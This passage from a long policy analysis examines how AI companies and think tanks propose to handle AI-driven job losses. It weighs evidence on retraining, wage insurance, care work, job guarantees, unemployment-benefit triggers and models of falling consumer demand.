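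OpenAI is funding others to work out the next round of detail. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026) and gave them a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its AI models. About half of the projects deal with jobs, taxes, ownership or benefits, and the rest with subjects such as energy, medicine and AI safety. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Tax Foundation will study how revenue would hold up if income moved from wages to profits.

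The projects run for six months and report in 2027, which leaves governments about a year, at best, to turn the findings into law before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's $200 million fund for trials and evaluations of economic policies is much larger but has the same time constraint.

### Google and the think tanks

Google makes the most modest assumptions about AI of the three companies. Its policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. On its policy site, Google says AI will "change far more jobs than it replaces". It therefore favours training, credentials and better data about jobs, and in April it endorsed 14 bipartisan workforce bills, according to PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills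 to shield US workers* (2026). But a spokesperson for the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told Axios (*Inside Google's AI jobs push*, 2026) that any strategy centred on workers must begin with their ability to have a union.

Training is a reasonable response to AI that works as a tool. But if Hassabis, who runs Google's own AI laboratory, is right about when AGI will arrive, a certificate in using AI would soon offer little protection.

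*AI 2040* (July 2026) is at the opposite extreme. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about runaway AI progress. The new scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Meanwhile, they let AI advance to the level of the best human experts and hold it there.

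Those systems take over most white-collar work during the 2030s, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text. Only about 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, according to the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) produced with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. The main social policy is a dividend that the government pays to all American adults from permit fees on computing and robots.

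Plan A is the only proposal here designed for a world in which hardly anyone earns a wage. Its weakness is political. The dividend depends on two rival governments agreeing to slow AI development, and Plan A puts its own odds at only 5–20%. Without that agreement, it forecasts superintelligence in 2030, which would leave a government far less time to set up a system of permits and payments.

The mainstream American think tanks mostly avoid the question of capability. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the centre-left Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the centrist group Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) call AI's effect on jobs "far less clear" than its effect on the economy. Based on the history of electricity,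 computers and the internet, they see the danger as disruption, not permanent job loss, and so propose better unemployment insurance, wage insurance and apprenticeships. This comes close to assuming tool AI, because it treats AI like earlier technologies that left people with plenty to do.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) lists policies under four headings (brakes, steers, buffers and shifts) rather than making a forecast. In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes, also asks policymakers to prepare for several scenarios.

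The American Enterprise Institute, on the right, and the Urban Institute, on the left, are making a more systematic attempt. Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker, and Gina Raimondo, the former Democratic commerce secretary, chair their joint commission. It will publish what it calls playbooks as it goes and a final report in 2027, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). OpenAI, one of its funders, says the commission will develop scenarios of low, moderate and high disruption and link each playbook to observable signs in the economy. This could supply the connection between forecast and policy that the other mainstream papers lack, provided the high scenario includes full automation, which Karger and colleagues' survey left out.

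| Paper | AI capability | Time frame | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | None stated; three speeds of disruption | None | Training grants, taxes on AI use, wealth funds |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI of today or within about a year | To about mid-2027 | Investment accounts, wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Superintelligence; projects that take people months | No date | Shorter-week pilots, portable benefits, Public Wealth Fund, higher taxes on capital |
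| Google, 2026 | A general-purpose technology that changes more jobs than it replaces | The present | Training, credentials, better data |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | AI at the level of top experts, then superintelligence | To 2040 | US–China agreement, citizen's dividend |
| Horwitz and Moller for Third Way, May 2026 | None stated; effect on jobs unclear | None | Unemployment and wage insurance, apprenticeships |
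| Equitable Growth, November 2026 | None stated; pace and size of job losses uncertain | The present | Help for workers who lose their jobs |
| AEI-Urban commission | None stated; low, moderate and high disruption | Final report in 2027 | Playbooks tied to economic indicators |

### Too modest, or only marketing

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andrew Hall calls the companies' proposals "remarkably modest" compared with what the populist left already wants, such as rent control, state-run grocery stores and heavy taxes on concentrated wealth. Those demands come while AI has cost few people their jobs. If the losses that Amodei forecasts arrived, Hall expects voters would ask for much more than a 32-hour week. They might want bans on AI in whole industries, a right for workers to veto automation, and taxes about ten times as aggressive as anything the companies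 have suggested.

Hall guesses that a real backlash will begin once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI, though he calls the figure arbitrary. That would mean 6% unemployment, up from 4.0% in November but well below the 10% at which Anthropic's second tier begins. If Hall is roughly right, the political fight would start while the framework's measures were still training grants and investment accounts.

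Hall's charge is fair for the shorter week and Google's training programmes, but less fair for a national wealth fund or a basic income. Those would be very large changes to American government, and the papers fall short on them by leaving out the size, the funding and the date. Hall wants the companies to measure AI's effects on work and commit in advance to share profits and compensate workers if unemployment passes a set level, rather than write bolder plans.

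Anthropic's framework, published a month after Hall's essay, goes part of the way. It asks for compulsory reporting by AI companies, including Anthropic, and it has triggers, but these start government programmes. Anthropic has pledged $350 million for research and fellowships. Beyond that, it writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it doesn't give an amount or a level of unemployment at which it would pay.

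Salvaggio (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*. He thinks the forecast is exaggerated and the policies serve to advertise it. He thinks OpenAI's section on entrepreneurs, which gives no role to any government, reads like a product pitch. The section on the "Right to AI" begins with underserved schools and libraries and moves on to faster expansion of the energy supply for AI. The wealth fund would tie every citizen's income to the industry's success. Fortune reported that critics similarly suspected the ideas were cover for "regulatory nihilism".

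Salvaggio's strongest evidence is a comparison with California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The bill included outside audits, incident reporting and a public computing cluster, all of which resemble ideas in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to regulation by a single state, or to the bill's details. Even so, the episode is a good reason to judge companies by the bills they support and oppose. Google's programme is modest, but by that test it has the merit of naming 14 bills.

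The other half of Salvaggio's argument looks weaker now. He wrote in April that OpenAI was steering the conversation toward imaginary problems, but METR's time horizon has kept growing rapidly since then. A company can also profit from a forecast that turns out to be true. Salvaggio's criticism conflicts with Hall's, because a paper bold enough to match the forecasts Hall compares it with would look to Salvaggio like a bigger advertisement.

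One defense of these papers is that nobody knows who will lose work. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists. Many people expected AI to replace them, and a subsidy designed for them would have gone to a group that turned out not to need it. On this view, it is better to repair general tools such as unemployment insurance, which work whatever the cause of the job loss. This is a strong argument against guessing which occupations will suffer, but a much weaker one against preparing for severe losses, because unemployment insurance pays for a limited time and is designed for workers who will find another job. If the range of possible outcomes is wide, it includes one in which workers don't find other jobs.

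A related defence is that some steps are worth taking in any scenario. One of the best examples in Anthropic's framework is upgrading unemployment insurance systems. Many American states still use old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions in the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Any large cash programme would need to pay people quickly and check who they are, so the upgrades would be useful even under full automation. Investment accounts are another example, since they are worth more the earlier they start. But the defence does not cover every measure in the framework, because Anthropic expects some of the early ones to become harmful if demand for labour falls permanently.

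The companies also present their papers as a way to open debate. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Altman described the paper to Axios as a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* advises suspicion of any company's motives but finds the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything from public institutions. The comparison was fair in April, and the companies are hardly to blame for governments' silence.

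Alexander's objection to this sort of gradualism is that nobody can regulate or react sensibly without knowing what outcome they are aiming for. He offers Plan A as a minimum standard, and says that when a politician promises retraining, people should ask where it all ends up. The defence that a set of proposals is only a starting point also weakens with each new round. Anthropic called its nine ideas a starting point in October 2025, and in June 2026 it still had not chosen among the taxes and payments that a world without enough work would need.

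## Retraining, wage insurance and care jobs

Companies, think tanks and politicians agree on training more readily than on any other remedy. Google backs it, and Anthropic includes it in its first two tiers. Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the bill would make the AI industry pay for training and for paid work that carries a credential. Training helps a laid-off worker only if the job it leads to still exists when the course ends, has room for another newcomer, and pays enough to make up for the months without a wage. Many training programmes failed to meet these conditions long before AI became a common worry.

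### What training has achieved so far

The most rigorous test of ordinary government training in the United States is the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) Gold Standard evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica ran for the Department of Labor. Mathematica reports that researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three levels of help between November 2011 and April 2013. The first group could use only the basic services open to everyone. The second could also get staff help, such as skills assessments and one-to-one counselling. The third could get staff help and money for training.

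Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* found that access to staff help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 over the next two and a half to three years, depending on the data source, compared with access to basic services alone. People with this access received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance. Adding money for training produced no measurable further gain within 30 months. Among people with access to that money who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it.

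Mathematica calls the training result inconclusive because many people trained without the programme's money. Half of those eligible for the money enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of those eligible only for staff help. If a course raised each trainee's pay by $3,000 a year, that nine-point gap would raise the group's average by only $270, which is easy to miss. The National Skills Coalition, which defends public training, objects that the study wasn't designed to judge vocational courses. The objection is fair against the claim that training doesn't work, but it doesn't show that ordinary government courses do.

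Sector training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry where employers are hiring, has done much better. In the WorkAdvance trials, four organisations in New York, Tulsa and Ohio screened applicants for basic skills, taught them an occupation, placed them with employers and stayed in touch afterwards. The trials had a sample of 2,564 people (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*). Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) report in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that people offered a place earned 14% more than the control group in the second year and 12% more after six years. The strongest site, Per Scholas, taught computer skills in 15 weeks. It cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the control group used, and raised earnings by nearly $28,700 over five years. Another site, St. Nick's Alliance, had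 almost no effect.

Longer programmes had larger or more lasting effects. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship, raised earnings by 39% in the second year and 34% in the fifth. Project Quest in San Antonio supports people through one to three years of college, mostly for health care jobs such as nursing, and its participants still earned 15% more in the eleventh year.

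Most of these gains came from moving people into better-paid jobs in an economy that had enough work, since the effect on employment usually faded within a few years. Sector training is also small and selective. The four sets of trials that Katz and colleagues review enrolled 6,465 people, all of whom had passed some form of screening. Unemployment at the bottom of Amodei's range would mean about ten million more people out of work.

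Individual trials also don't measure how a programme affects other job seekers. If the number of vacancies is fixed, a trainee who gets a job takes it from another applicant. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment by Crépon and colleagues in which job-search help for some young people displaced others where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sector programmes reduce this problem by choosing industries that are short of workers, which would not be possible if AI weakened demand for workers in most industries at once.

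Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme from 1974 for workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring, is a closer precedent for AI because it was designed for lasting job losses. It offered workers about $10,000 a year towards training for two years, plus extended unemployment benefits worth about $15,000 a year while they trained. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so chance partly decided which workers got help. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used this variation to study about 300,000 workers. Those who took up the programme gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain.

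By the tenth year, however, their annual earnings were no higher than other workers'. Hyman thinks their skills had become obsolete. He estimates the programme's rate of return at between 0% and 9.1%, which he treats as a lower bound. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends that help for workers displaced by AI combine compensation with adjustment, as this programme did.

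### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

Hyman has since studied workers in occupations exposed to AI, meaning that software could perform many of their tasks. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared workers in more than 100,000 periods of government-funded training with similar workers who got only job-search help. Common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, a co-author told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Training raised exposed workers' pay by about $1,470 a quarter, or nearly $6,000 a year. Trainees who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained 29% less than those who trained for more general work.

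In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate the gain at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute most of it to workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

These results are encouraging for tool AI and the early stages of partial automation, but the sample leaves out the people who matter most in the developers' forecasts. Hyman and colleagues included only workers with earnings in every quarter they observed before and after the course, so the study can't show whether training helps people find a job. It also follows workers for only three quarters after the course. The 2025 analysis also found that the gains were concentrated in the years when employers most needed staff.

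Evidence on training programmes during downturns is mixed. Hyman and colleagues note that a review of more than 200 evaluations found signs that such programmes work better when unemployment is high, and WorkAdvance enrolled participants when the national rate was around 8%. But a trainee's advantage over other applicants can persist in a slump even as the total number of jobs falls.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could handle a change of job. Of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI, 23.9 million score above the median, while 3.3 million are poorly placed to change jobs. The rating is useful for deciding whom to help first. But it covers only workers' own resources, and even well-prepared people would have a harder time finding work if millions of them applied for the same jobs.

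### The length of a course

An 18-month course that starts in December 2026 ends in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times during the course, from 27 hours (about two thirds of a full-time week) to 864 hours (about five months of full-time work). The table applies the same calculation to real programmes.

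| Programme | Usual length | Effect on earnings | Growth in AI's time horizon during the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | 15 weeks | 26% higher in year 2 | About 2-fold |
| Government courses in the Mathematica trial | About 5 months | No measurable gain in 30 months | About 2.6-fold |
| Year Up | 1 year | 34% higher in year 5 | 10-fold |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | About 2 years | $50,000 over ten years, then nothing | 100-fold |
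| Project Quest | 1 to 3 years | 15% higher in year 11 | 10-fold to 1,000-fold |

A 32-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean 32 times as many lost jobs. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the calculation is more relevant to bookkeeping or coding courses than to nursing courses.

A short retraining course leaves less time for the target job to disappear, but Hyman found that the gains from retraining faded only in states where training was short. Durable skills usually take longer to learn, but choosing a long course requires predicting what AI will be unable to do several years from now.

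Per Scholas shows that a training provider can adapt, but it had about ten years to move from teaching computer repair in the early 2000s to teaching a wider range of IT skills. Its results, the best in the WorkAdvance trials, may also be the hardest to repeat, because IT is close to programming, where AI has recently improved fastest.

### Wage insurance

Workers don't have to take a retraining course to receive wage insurance. If a worker who earned $60,000 takes a job at $40,000, a scheme that pays half the gap for two years adds $10,000 a year. The payment makes it worthwhile to take a new job quickly instead of holding out for the old salary.

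From 2002, Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. The age limit lets economists compare workers who were just old enough to qualify with those who were slightly too young. Anthropic cites a study by Hyman and others as evidence that wage insurance shortens time out of work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax receipts, but acknowledges that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

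That evidence is good enough to justify a larger trial. But the American result comes from older workers who lost their jobs to trade. Amodei's forecast is about entry-level office jobs, and graduates who can't find a first job have no previous wage to insure.

The self-financing result would not hold under full automation. If computers could do the work for five dollars an hour, a full-time job would pay about $10,000 a year. The scheme described above would have to pay $25,000 a year, more than twice the wage, and after two years the worker would have only the $10,000 wage. Income tax would recover little of that cost.

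Anthropic's position on wage insurance is also hard to reconcile with its own warning against tying income more closely to having a job if demand for labour falls permanently. In its third tier, it recommends higher caps and a longer duration for wage insurance, which pays only people who have found a job. It pairs this with relief for people without work. The combination makes sense while some jobs remain, but would make less sense the longer jobs stayed scarce.

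### Care work as the destination

The usual suggestion for retrained workers is work that needs a person's hands or presence, such as care, teaching and the skilled trades. A commentary in the Miami Herald complains that people in the tech industry say "learn a trade" by default, and argues that advice to acquire creativity and emotional intelligence is not a plan for a laid-off worker.

The evidence is strongest for care jobs. Project Quest's participants, who trained mainly for health care, kept their gains for more than a decade. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect care and service jobs to grow to more than half of the workforce if AI progress is rapid. Under partial automation, these jobs are essential and still need people, so in principle their pay can rise as AI makes other things cheaper.

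Whether care pay rises depends on how many people enter the sector and who pays them. Suppose the sector employs 20 million people and five million former office workers want to join. If families and governments spend no more on wages, pay must fall by 20% for the sector to employ everyone. Keeping pay the same would require 25% more spending. Former office workers would also start at the bottom of a sector where wages are often already low.

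Licensing rules slow workers' entry into new jobs. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certification, and Anthropic wants federal money for states that shorten the path to one. That would help newcomers start sooner, but it would also put pressure on existing workers' wages sooner.

Much of the extra spending would have to be public, because the people who most need care often can't pay for it. Anthropic points out that health care and schools have long been short of staff at current levels of funding. Its second tier of proposals would pay higher benefits to people who take jobs in shortage areas such as health care, education and elder care, and its third would spend part of the wealth AI creates on such work. A government that still depended on taxing wages would struggle to fund this, because its revenue would fall as its spending rose.

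The protection that physical work offers may also be temporary. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, score AI at 0.95 out of 1 for written comprehension, 0.10 for manual dexterity and zero for strength, and use these scores in their projection to 2030. Capable robots would raise the last two scores. Even without such robots, they project that 93% of 236 occupations in fields including finance, law, health care and office work will be at moderate risk by 2030 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They calculate this figure from assumed adoption rates.

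Gupta and Kumar also identify 17 new kinds of job, mostly in supervising and governing AI. In their own example, one human reviewer checks the work of fifty bookkeeping systems, which suggests that these jobs won't employ many people.

Some patients may always want a human nurse. If that preference is strong enough, a machine is not a real substitute, and the cost of compute no longer caps the nurse's pay. Care would then be the most important of the "nostalgic jobs" in Korinek and Suh's model. But patients would still need income to pay the nurse, and under full automation that income would have to come from capital or the state.

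### Guaranteed jobs

A job guarantee removes the need for a private employer. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for one on 17 September. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes the guarantee as an enforceable legal right to a good job for every adult who wants one. The federal government would pay, and local communities would run the programme. The jobs would include looking after children and older people, building public transport and protecting the environment.

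Pressley first introduced the resolution in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and she justifies it by citing discrimination and recessions, not AI. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) gives the minimum pay as $25 an hour.

At that rate, a full-time job costs $52,000 a year before benefits, equipment and supervision. Employing the ten million extra unemployed people at the bottom of Amodei's range would cost about $520 billion a year, and employing the roughly 27 million at the top would cost $1.4 trillion. An economy that had grown by a third, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, could afford this if the government could tax the owners of capital who received the gain. The resolution calls for a programme but does not create or fund one.

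A job guarantee suits partial automation better than the other policies in this section. It doesn't require a forecast of which private jobs will last, and its wage doesn't fall as more workers join. It would also push low-wage employers to pay more, which Pressley's office considers an advantage.

If full automation let machines do the guaranteed work better and more cheaply, a job guarantee would in effect be a basic income that people had to attend work to receive. The case for it would then rest on the benefits of work other than pay.

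### What work gives besides pay

Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, review research on people who live without ordinary jobs. They work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. People who lose a job against their will become less satisfied with life, and their mental and physical health gets worse. The harm goes beyond the lost income and grows with time. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. In a recent American poll cited in the review, 67% of respondents thought people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

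Retired people are generally content if they chose to stop working, although some lose a sense of purpose and their memory and reasoning may decline faster. Unemployed people often become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from being out of work when others expect you to have a job. That harm would be greatest under partial automation, when some people lose their jobs and most of their neighbours do not. It might fade if hardly anyone worked, but norms usually change slowly.

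The Gulf states come closest to having a large job guarantee. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Chan and colleagues find that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing. These jobs also make citizens unwilling to accept lower wages in the private sector and dependent on continued state funding.

The review concludes that cash alone is "highly insufficient" and that choice matters more than employment itself. It is a selective survey, and none of the groups it covers lived in a society where machines did most of the work. But it gives a reason to prefer a voluntary job guarantee, alongside volunteering and other civic roles, over a system that pays people only if they take whatever job is available.

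### What the companies offer

In September 2025, in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, OpenAI committed to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, about 6% of the labour force. Its partners include Walmart and John Deere, and a spokesperson expected a jobs platform to match certified workers with employers by about mid-2026, according to Fortune (2025). By October, in a workforce blueprint, OpenAI (2025) had described the goal more loosely, as helping 10 million Americans "improve their AI skills".

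The first course runs inside ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's New AI Foundations Course Promises 'Job-Ready' Skills and Credential* reports that OpenAI was testing its certificates at Arizona State University and the California State University system. OpenAI was still building the jobs platform when Nayak testified on its behalf before the House education and workforce committee. The company has reported more than 2 million users of its online academy, but that figure counts people who have used the learning materials, not certificate holders.

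The courses range from the basics of using AI at work to prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for a model. That skill is valuable while AI needs careful direction. But OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028, nearly two years before the pledge ends, and such a system would need far less instruction.

OpenAI also cites studies in which workers with AI skills earn more, although they might have earned more without those skills. Hyman and colleagues found that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained less than those who trained for something more general. As for the jobs platform, Anthropic summarizes trials in several countries as showing that job recommendation systems have modest effects on whether people find work.

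The certificates cost little and the course is open to anyone with ChatGPT, so the certificates are reasonable to offer in the meantime. But they are a poor match for the future OpenAI expects by 2030.

Anthropic offers training to its business customers and encourages them to move staff to new roles instead of dismissing them. But it writes that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour across most of the economy, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium". Amodei, its chief executive, described AI as such a substitute in January. The company still proposes to expand retraining when unemployment reaches 10%, although he expects the condition under which it thinks retraining could fail.

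Anthropic responds that its early tiers are meant to give governments time to learn what they are dealing with. Short sector courses can do that, because a programme like Per Scholas recovers its cost within a couple of years. A two-year course with the same funding would produce its first graduates after AI's time horizon had grown a hundredfold.

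## Unemployment benefits, shorter weeks and slower rollout

Even the best training courses take months, and some people will still be looking for work when they finish. Several proposals try to give workers and governments more time by paying unemployed people for longer, sharing the remaining work among more people, or making firms automate more slowly. Anthropic says it aims to "buy time—month by month, and year by year".

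These policies provide time to adjust, and how that time can be used depends on how capable AI becomes. With tool AI, a laid-off accountant needs a few months to find another job, which is what unemployment insurance is designed for. Under partial automation, people may need years to move into the tasks that still require them, and some will never manage it. Under full automation, waiting doesn't lead back to a job at the old wage, so the time is useful mainly to governments, which need it to set up the taxes, funds and payments that would replace wages.

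### Unemployment insurance and the 2020 failure

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, which pays laid-off workers part of their old wage, usually for up to 26 weeks, while they look for a new job. Extended Benefits, a federal-state programme from 1970, adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work, and research showing that household spending drops sharply when benefits run out.

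*Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) explains that triggers based on two statistics turn the extra weeks of benefits on and off.

- **The insured unemployment rate** is the share of workers covered by the insurance who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. In every state, the extension starts when this rate reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years. Most states also have a rule that starts it at 6%, whatever happened in earlier years.
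- **The total unemployment rate** comes from a monthly household survey and includes people who don't claim benefits. States can choose whether to use it. It adds 13 weeks at 6.5% and 20 weeks at 8%, as long as the rate is at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years.

Since 1980, the insured unemployment rate has excluded people on extended benefits, so it falls when people exhaust their regular benefits, just as it does when they find jobs. Minnesota's extension began in May 2020 and ended that December, after the insured rate had fallen to 4.80%. Counting people on extended benefits, 7.41% of the labour force was still claiming, and the share was rising. For this reason, Extended Benefits ended too early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving them.

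Some states also chose the less suitable statistic. In November 2020, the unemployment rate was 6.7% in Alabama and 7.3% in Arkansas, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-44* (2020). Both rates were high enough to continue the extension under the optional survey rule, but neither state had adopted that rule, and the extension had ended in both by mid-October.

Congress filled the gap with programmes that also had expiry dates. The Century Foundation's *12 million workers facing jobless benefit cliff december 26* warned that only 2.9 million people could move to Extended Benefits when the pandemic programmes ended. Congress renewed the programmes within days of the deadline, but Bell and colleagues report that about 185,000 Californians had already run out of benefits and could not claim again until March 2021.

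The comparison with earlier years would be a bigger problem if AI caused lasting job losses. In May 2012, California's unemployment rate was still 10.9%, but nearly 100,000 people lost Extended Benefits because the rate was no longer far enough above its level in earlier years. If AI pushed unemployment to 15% and held it there, the survey trigger would end the extra weeks after about two years, even though jobs would be just as scarce.

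### The triggers that AI companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both want extra help to start without a new vote in Congress. Anthropic would make extended benefits automatic and uniform across states. OpenAI wants the government to measure how AI affects wages and unemployment and to expand help once the figures pass "pre-defined thresholds" (quoted in Energy Connects' *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*). The help would include more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash assistance and training vouchers, and would end when conditions stabilise, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* adds wage insurance and says existing programmes must work properly first, but gives no figure for any threshold.

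Choosing a number wouldn't solve two problems with OpenAI's wording. Its summary refers to "AI-driven disruption", so the government would have to establish how many job losses AI had caused, which researchers cannot yet do even for young office workers. Unemployment can also stabilise at a high level, and a rule that ends help when the rate stops rising would then cut people off while unemployment was still high, as happened in California in 2012.

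The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the idea of an adaptive safety net but objects that OpenAI's package for "industry-specific displacement" resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose strict eligibility rules excluded many workers. Help would again depend on why a worker lost their job.

Even a simple unemployment trigger can miss most of the job losses, because official statistics don't count people who stop looking for work as part of the labour force. Suppose 7 million people in a labour force of 170 million are unemployed, a rate of 4.1%, and another 15 million then lose their jobs to AI. If all 15 million keep looking for work, the rate rises to 12.9% (22 million out of 170 million). If 10 million of them stop looking, it rises to only 7.5% (12 million out of 160 million).

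In that case one job in eleven has disappeared, but Anthropic's second tier doesn't begin, because it starts at about 10% unemployment. Extended Benefits would add 13 weeks in states that use the survey rate, not the 20 weeks that start at 8%. The 10 million who stopped looking would probably not get Extended Benefits, because claimants normally have to search for work.

This happened on a smaller scale in the pandemic. Bell and colleagues quote Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, who said that published unemployment rates had "dramatically understated" how far the labour market had deteriorated. Many people had stopped looking for work because of infection risks or childcare. With AI, they might stop because their occupation no longer hires, a problem that would not ease as infection risks did once vaccines arrived.

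Cuts in hours can leave the unemployment rate unchanged. If employers cut the hours of all 163 million people with jobs by a fifth, the economy would lose as much work as if 33 million people had been laid off, while unemployment would stay at 4.1%. Other signals would each capture something the unemployment rate misses, but each has a weakness as a trigger.

| Signal | What it would catch | Weakness as a trigger |
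|---|---|---|
| Share of 25-to-54-year-olds with a job | People who stop looking | Misses young graduates and cuts in hours |
| Total hours worked | Shorter shifts and forced part-time work | Also falls when people choose to work less |
| Vacancies for beginners | Firms that stop recruiting | Also fall when interest rates rise |
| Wages in exposed occupations | People who keep their jobs at lower pay | The average can rise when the lowest-paid lose their jobs |
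| Labour share | Growth that goes mainly to owners | Moves slowly, and statisticians revise it later |

The share of 25-to-54-year-olds with a job is probably the best main trigger for income support. It falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work, and retirement hardly affects it. The law should compare it with a fixed year, such as 2025, so that a lasting loss doesn't start to look normal. A second trigger based on entry-level vacancies would cover the group in Amodei's forecast. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) predicts that hiring freezes will appear before layoffs and be the hardest form of job loss to detect, because the only sign is an absence of new jobs.

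### Who buys the output

Anthropic's third tier describes unemployment at levels "never before sustained" in an economy with record output. Anyone who forecasts this combination has to say who would buy the output. Workers spend most of what they earn, while owners of capital save more of their income, so firms that replace workers may also lose customers.

Chen turns this worry into a model. Each firm saves money by replacing staff with AI, but its staff are other firms' customers. As they spend less, profit margins shrink everywhere, and firms respond by replacing more people. New tasks that need people work against this spiral, and the model has three outcomes:

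- If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share holds up or rises.
- If AI is faster but its capabilities grow more slowly than a certain threshold, the labour share falls and settles at a lower level.
- If AI capabilities grow faster than the threshold, the spiral feeds itself and the labour share falls toward zero unless the government intervenes.

Falling prices also work against the spiral, because the same wage buys more, but Chen assumes they are too weak to stop it. That assumption is more likely to hold if firms keep their cost savings as profit, if households spend mostly on things AI does not make cheaper, such as housing, and if mortgage payments stay fixed while wages fall.

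Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different values for all the uncertain quantities. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. Some of its assumptions are deliberately harsh, such as that owners spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, when Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents.

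The calibration also has a flaw. Leaving out new tasks, the threshold is

(1 − βc) / (βc) × f

where β is the strength of the feedback (0.30), c is the share of extra income that workers spend (0.85) and f is the ease with which firms replace people (0.15). That comes to about 0.44, or 44% growth in AI capability a year, and new tasks raise it further. Chen's extreme scenario assumes 40% growth. By this formula the labour share should settle at a lower level, yet Chen presents the scenario as the runaway case. The model is useful for explaining how a spiral could happen, but the 14% is weak evidence about how likely one is.

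A simpler check uses the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic. If output without AI is 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40. If workers spend 85% of their income and owners 35%, households buy 65. With AI, output is 132 and the labour share is 45%, so workers receive 59 and owners 73. Households then buy 76, about 17% more than without AI, although workers spend slightly less.

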